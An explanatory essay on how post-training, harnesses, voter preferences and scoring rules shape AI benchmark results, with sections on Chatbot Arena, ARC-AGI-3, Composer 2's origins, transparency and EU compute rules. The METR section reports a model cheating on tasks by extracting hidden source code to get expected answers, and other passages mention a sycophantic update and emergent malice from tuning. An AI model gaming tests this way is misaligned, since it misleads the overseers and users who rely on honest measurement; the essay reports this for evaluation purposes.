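Wang and Heckel slightly overstate their case when they conclude that many published gains from post-training reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. The second step of their practice is reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it gives the base model much of the training the tuned versions had already received. The result is good evidence that the ability was within the base model's reach, but a user who asks the untuned model for help would still get a much worse answer. The testing conditions also changed between the two columns. The tuned Llama model's score fell after practice, perhaps because Wang and Heckel limited answers to 3,072 tokens.

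Models distilled from R1 stayed consistently ahead even after all models had practised, which fits the earlier evidence that distillation passed on new methods.

### Tuning to the voters

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard founded in 2023, lets anyone type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can't memorise the test because users keep writing new prompts, but they can learn what voters like.

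*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

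Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions raises a score partly through luck. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference well within the margin of error. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. If 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, as is usual, that 38-point lead means winning about 55% of votes.

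Their simulations are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect. The gain is about 100 points for ten private versions in one passage, but about 50 points for twenty in another.

Companies with many models on the leaderboard collected more of its data. By the study's estimate, Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The data is useful for preparing models for the leaderboard because users repeat prompts. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

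To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures that differed only in how much Arena data they contained. They compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the leaderboard, using GPT-4o as the judge:

| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
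| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but knowledge, as measured by MMLU, did not improve. MMLU is a narrow test, so the model may have improved at other things Arena users ask for. The judge was a model, so the experiment does not directly show how many human votes a model trained on the data would win.

The leaderboard's operators rejected the charge of favouritism. They replied that any developer could test models before release, that this testing helps developers find the version people like best, and that the simulations exaggerated the effect of selection. The reply is convincing about lucky scores, because the effect of luck fades as a published model collects new votes. It is less convincing about general quality, because a version chosen for its appeal to Arena voters will keep its advantage on the leaderboard even if it is no better at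 anything else.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score that put the model second on Chatbot Arena. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. When the leaderboard's operators added the version that people could download, it ranked around 32nd. The operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules. Both versions were called Llama 4 Maverick, so the gap in rank presumably came mostly from post-training.

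### Controlling for style

Since 2024 the operators have also published ranks that control for style. They add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γx)

Here r_A and r_B are the models' scores, and x is the difference in style between the two answers, measured by their length and their use of headings, lists and bold text. The number γ, estimated from all the votes, measures how much style affects votes.

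Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, so the total inside the brackets is 0.41. If A's longer, more heavily formatted answers account for 0.30 of that, the difference in scores is 0.11, and A would win about 53% of the time if both models wrote in the same style. When the operators first made this adjustment, GPT-4o mini and other small models with long, well-formatted answers fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

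The adjustment counts only length and formatting, so it removes too much when the extra length is useful and too little when flattery or a confident tone won the vote. A large change in rank after the adjustment suggests that presentation won many of the votes, but the adjusted rank still doesn't measure substance alone.

### One model, several scores

A private test set makes memorisation less likely. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles reports leading scores only on tasks it has not published. Even so, these scores can depend heavily on the software around the model.

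ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games without instructions. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse its work.

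The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $18,817, compared with about $26,000 for the run on the Standard harness that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

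The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores can't come from pretraining or post-training alone, since the model was the same. Post-training may still have contributed, if OpenAI trained Astra to work with access to its earlier reasoning. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, though the other score may be more useful to someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own software.

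The rules for counting a success can matter even more. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 programming tasks and normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules as a failure.

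GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules more often than any public model METR had tested. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) published estimates under different rules, and R&D World reports a third:

| How METR counted attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
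| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measure. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks properly. Counting it as success gives credit for work nobody asked for. Leaving it out removes most of the evidence about several long tasks. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different prompts might have produced different results from the same weights.

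### When a capable model looks poor

Tests can also understate ability. The Llama base model that scored 0.6% on MATH-500 and later reached 40.5% could already do some mathematics, but it had probably been failing to answer in a form the grader could read.

Wang and Heckel found similar effects in a test of clinical diagnosis based on real hospital cases. Google's Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9%, worse than guessing, before practice on the task and 42.3% afterward. MedGemma, a medical version with 4 billion parameters, rose from 69.4% to 86%. But practice without any solved examples could fail badly. One Qwen model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers because the training rewarded only agreement among its own answers.

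Large companies can make the same mistake with their own models. In July 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to a harness that did not retain the model's reasoning or condense long conversations. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level, while Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but the later difference between Astra's two scores makes it more credible.

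Such underestimates also make post-training's contribution look larger than it is, because an unfamiliar format usually lowers a base model's score more than a post-trained model's, as it did on GSM8K when the prompt contained no examples.

### Whether practised skill carries over

Skill gained by practising a task is still real skill at that task, just as a lawyer who has drafted a thousand leases is better at drafting leases. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider such practice improper, and Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary scores, without extra tuning, are useful for judging whether a model is ready for use. If a company needs a model to fix Python bugs like those in a benchmark, a model trained on such bugs is the better choice.

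*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers work on each popular benchmark until it can no longer distinguish between their models. A benchmark starts as a sample of a wider skill. Once developers prepare for it more than for the rest of that skill, its score becomes weaker evidence of how well a model will do other work.

Training is most likely to help with new tasks that combine the same steps differently, as it did with the invented string operations. Learning to pick a lettered option or to please Arena voters helps with far fewer tasks.

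*GDPevo* (2026) is designed to test whether agents carry over what they learn from one set of business tasks to another. It has 24 groups of ten tasks each. An agent practises on five tasks in a group and then takes the other five, which recombine rules from the first five in the same business setting. The overlap is only partial because, if the practice tasks demonstrated the whole procedure, a better score might only mean that the agent had copied a template. Some overlap is still needed, because a flat score would not show that the agent was unable to learn if the practice contained nothing useful for the test.

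## What outsiders can find out about how a model was made

A benchmark score measures a finished model. Outsiders can't tell from the model's answers alone which stage of training produced the score, and few of them have access to much else.

### Four levels of access

| Who | What they can observe | What they can learn about training |
|---|---|---|
| User of a product | Answers that depend on the model, system prompt and harness together | Very little, though they can judge whether the product suits their work |
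| Researcher with API access | Many answers to the same prompt, under settings they choose | How reliable an ability is, and whether behaviour has changed since an earlier test |
| Holder of open weights | The probability of every token, the model's internal activity and the effect of further tuning | What post-training changed, if the developer also released the base model |
| Evaluator inside the laboratory | Saved versions from each stage, training data, graders and logs | What each stage added, if they can rerun parts of the training |

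An API lets a researcher's software send prompts to a model directly, without the chat product. A researcher can ask the same question 200 times and find that the model answers it correctly three times, which a user who asks once would almost certainly miss. But the researcher can't tell from those answers how often the base model would have succeeded. Cost also limits this work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that only 5 of 13 companies disclose that they give outside researchers free API credits.

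Anyone with a model's open weights can keep it indefinitely and repeat a test exactly. If they also have the base model, they can compare the two models' pass@k scores or measure how many tokens tuning changed, as Lin and colleagues did with Llama 2. The weights contain no record of how many attempts the model made in reinforcement learning or who wrote its example answers. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute released the data and intermediate versions as well as the weights, which gives outsiders most of what an insider would have.

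Even an insider may need to train extra versions of the model, each without one of the stages, which could be very expensive for a frontier model.

### How Composer 2's base came to light

Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model for its programming tool, in March 2026. The announcement presented the model as Cursor's own and mentioned no other company's model. The same day, according to techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026), a user on X posted a screenshot from the API in which the model's identifier began with "kimi-k2p5-rl". The identifier points to reinforcement learning and to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

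Cursor then confirmed the base model, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. In it, Moonshot described Cursor's work as continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training", and said that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute used to make Composer 2 came from its base model, Kimi, and the rest from Cursor's own training. He said this was why the two models' test results differed so much. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the figure as a quarter of the *pretraining*, which would exclude reinforcement learning from the total. But techbird365 quotes Robinson as referring to all the compute behind the final model.

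If he is right, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot did on the base model. Cursor's compute included continued pretraining, so the figure does not give the split between pretraining and post-training. Like the compute shares of larger developers, it also doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from Cursor.

The evidence about Composer 2's origins came from an identifier that Cursor had left visible, and then from the two companies. Using the model could not have settled the question. Phrasing similar to Kimi's could also have come from training on Kimi's answers, and a model asked what it is can repeat a name from its training data or a system prompt. Strong test results would not have ruled Kimi out, because extensive further training can change a model's scores. If Cursor had released the weights, researchers could have compared them with Kimi's directly.

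The compute share is even harder to check, because two developers could reach the same behaviour with very different amounts of training if one wasted most of its attempts. Outsiders have only Robinson's word for the figure, and Cursor had an interest in emphasising its own contribution.

Knowing a model's base makes later comparisons more useful. On Cursor's internal benchmark, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, according to The Decoder. Cursor had not named the base of Composer 1.5, so the 17-point gain could have come from a better base, more training by Cursor, or both. Composer 2.5 starts from the same version of Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2, according to a Cursor launch post quoted by Digital Applied (2026). Any difference between those two models must therefore come from what Cursor did afterwards, including changes to its harness.

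### What developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in the latest edition, from December 2025. The fall partly reflects stricter scoring, since 55 of the indicators were new and the team tightened others. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30%.

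Scores were lowest on the 34 indicators about how companies build their models. IBM met all 34, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI met at most three each. Four results bear directly on how much each stage and each group of workers contributes:

- **Data work.** The index asks for the main sources of new human-written data, the instructions workers received, and their pay, location and protections. On the 12 indicators about acquiring data, which include these, OpenAI met one, Anthropic three and Google four.
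- **Compute.** Only IBM and the business-software company Writer disclosed how much compute the final training run took, or how much they used including experiments.
- **Post-training.** Seven of the 13 companies named the abilities they had specifically trained for in post-training. About half described their training stages and what each was meant to achieve, fewer than in earlier editions.
- **Test questions in the training data.** No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

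IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, of which $4 million was for processing data, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. Post-training therefore cost as much as the final pretraining run. Granite is a small model, so its proportions are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra, and outsiders cannot make the same calculation for Astra.

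A company can release a model's weights without being open about how it trained the model. Anyone can download DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but the companies scored 32 and 26 on the index, both below average. The scores are for flagship models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and the companies may have changed their practices since.

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, mostly cover test results and safeguards, as OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does. They contain much less about training data. The card for GPT-5.2 lists the groups of people who supplied data, but not how much they supplied.

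Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies reported tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts others need to repeat the tests and check the results. Only three companies published tests of how well their safeguards worked. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Google was significantly late with its model card for Gemini 2.5, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

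### Who publishes base-model loss

Log-perplexity would give outsiders a measure of the model before post-training. Among developers of closed frontier models, OpenAI published its figures in November 2026 and Microsoft followed. In his thezvi newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to do the same. He argues that the numbers don't have to be comparable between companies at first, because the change from one of a company's models to the next is already informative.

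Anthropic may have legal reasons to wait. It had recently sold shares to the public and, until 14 December, was in a quiet period, which restricts what a company can say. Mowshowitz adds that investors could ask why the share-sale filing left out such a number and challenge every choice made in producing it. These reasons do not apply to Google, which has been a public company for two decades.

The figures would also matter for safety rules. In OpenAI's post, Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass certain limits, based partly on log-perplexity, until they can understand and monitor their models better. Such an agreement would need a way to verify what each company reports. Anyone can calculate an open base model's loss on text they choose, but for a closed model, outsiders have to trust the developer or someone the developer has given access.

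### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes documentation for three audiences:

1. The AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, can request details of the architecture, the training process, the data, the computing resources and the energy used.
2. Companies that build the model into their own products must receive information about its intended tasks, technical requirements and limitations, and about the type and origin of its training data.
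3. The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

Most of the information that would help someone estimate post-training's contribution is therefore in the file for the regulator. Providers of open-source models must still publish the summary, but they are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models.

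The Commission could not fine providers for breaching these duties until 2 August 2026. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems that summer, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still lists August 2026 as the start of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The law also has to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) look for a significant change in the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, they use compute. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if

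compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

The new provider has to document only the modification and its data. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold for becoming a new provider is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

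By Robinson's figures, Cursor used three times the original compute, which is nine times the limit. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications would reach the limit at first, and Composer 2 appears to be one of the few that do.

The rule uses compute as a measure of how much a model has changed, but a small amount of compute can change a model a lot. The insecure-code tuning that made GPT-4o broadly malicious, for example, would have used only a tiny fraction of the compute the rule requires. The rule also applies only to companies other than the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further training by the original developer never creates a new model in law, whether before or after release. OpenAI could use more compute for reinforcement learning than it had for pretraining, and the result would still legally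 be the same model, though OpenAI would have to keep its documentation up to date.

### How the law counts post-training

The guidelines use two definitions of training compute. For most models, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, providers must add up all the compute that contributed to its abilities, including tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward this total.

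Several expensive parts of post-training do not count even under the wider definition:

- training reward models
- training the teacher models used in distillation
- testing the model, including adversarial testing
- experiments that fail, or that only teach the researchers something

The choice of definition can determine whether a company becomes a provider. Suppose a model took 240 units of compute to train, so the limit for a modifier is 80. Another company runs reinforcement learning on it, using 80 units to generate attempts and 20 to update the weights. If only the updates count, the company has used 20 units and stays below the limit. If the attempts count too, it has used 100 and becomes a provider. The wider definition probably includes the attempts, since they are a form of private synthetic data, but it is less clear whether the narrower one does.

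Leaving out teachers can make a distilled model look cheap by the official count, even if its teacher was expensive to train.

Outsiders can make rough estimates of their own for open models. The Commission's approximation is six operations per parameter per training token. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, which is based on Kimi K2.5, uses 32 billion of its parameters at a time, and Digital Applied gives 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi's pretraining. Multiplying these gives

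6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

This estimate leaves out any later training by Moonshot. If the estimated compute was a quarter of Composer 2's total, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵, slightly above the 10²⁵ at which the law presumes systemic risk. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and its formula is meant for models that use all their parameters at once, so this estimate is too rough to classify Composer 2. But it suggests that a company could move a model above the threshold through its own training.

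*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

### One name, several models

A provider can change a model without changing its name. It can replace the weights, edit the system prompt, or save money by quantising the weights, which means storing them with less precision. The user may notice only that the answers seem different.

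Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check open models that other companies serve through an API. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a reference copy of the weights, then calculates

D = (average similarity of two API answers) + (average similarity of two reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity of an API answer and a reference answer)

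If the two sources behave identically, D should be close to zero. If the similarities were, for example, 0.62, 0.60 and 0.52, D would be 0.18. To see whether chance could explain that, the tester pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D. If fewer than 1% of the random splits give 0.18 or more, the API is probably serving something different.

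The test had a median success rate of 77% at detecting various alterations to a model, using about ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024 and found that the answers from 11 of them differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

The test detects a difference but doesn't identify its cause, which could be quantisation, a different prompt or further tuning. It is also harder to use on closed models because, without a reference copy, outsiders can only compare current answers with any that someone saved earlier.

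Changes to closed models have since caused larger problems. In the week in April 2025 when OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, ChatGPT offered three versions of the model under the name "GPT-4o", so a researcher who recorded only the name could not say which one they had tested. Every company in the transparency index published a change log, but six, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, did not disclose how they number and retire versions. Wan and colleagues warn that this makes it hard for other developers to be sure they are using the right version.

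### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Such evaluators could learn things that no one can learn by testing a model through its API. They could compare saved versions from before and after reinforcement learning, inspect the graders, check how many people wrote or ranked the data, and confirm published figures such as log-perplexity.

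How much the public learns from this depends on what the evaluators may publish. The public can read METR's report on Anthropic only with parts removed. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the full version contains Anthropic's log-perplexity figures, though he has no inside information. If he is right, an outside organisation has already seen the figures that others are asking for. Readers of the public version can use METR's conclusions but can't redo the reasoning behind them.

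OpenAI's loss figures have the opposite weakness, because anyone can read them but OpenAI measured them itself on private code. The evidence would be strongest if an outside evaluator repeated the measurement and the company published the result.

### What common observations support

Most people will never have that kind of access and have to judge a model from what they see in use.

| Observation | What it supports | What it does not support |
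|---|---|---|
| A high benchmark score | The model can do these tasks with this prompt, harness and budget | It does other work equally well, or a particular training stage produced the skill |
| A pleasant style | The tuning or system prompt favours that style | The answers are correct, or the base model is strong |
| A refusal | This version of the product declines this request in this wording | The model lacks the knowledge, or the refusal comes from its weights rather than a prompt or filter |
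| A failure on one prompt | The model sometimes fails at this | It can't do the task |
| A sudden improvement | The model, prompt or harness may have changed, or chance favoured the second attempt | Someone corrected the answer by hand, or the company pretrained a new model |
| A strong open base model | Later training had a good starting point | Every product built on it is good, or the company that built the product added little |

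A single failed prompt is probably the most common source of wrong conclusions. A model that solves a problem 70% of the time will fail three users in ten on their first attempt. If only those three post their results, the model will look incapable.

Anyone choosing a model for serious work can get better evidence with a small test of their own:

1. Collect tasks from real work that have never been online, and write down what counts as success before seeing any answers. Fifty tasks are enough to reveal large differences. If a model solves 60% of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and with 200 tasks it is about seven.
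2. Record the exact version, the date, the system prompt, the tools, the reasoning setting and the limit on answer length.
3. Run each task several times. Report how often a single attempt succeeds, and separately how often at least one does. The second figure matters only if someone can recognise the correct answer.
4. Make a serious attempt to bring out the ability before concluding that it is missing. Add worked examples, allow longer answers, try the developer's recommended harness and check whether the grader is rejecting correct answers for their format. Put the same effort into every model in the comparison.
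5. Have people who know the subject grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and check facts separately from style.
6. Save the answers and repeat part of the test every few months, or whenever the product starts to behave differently.
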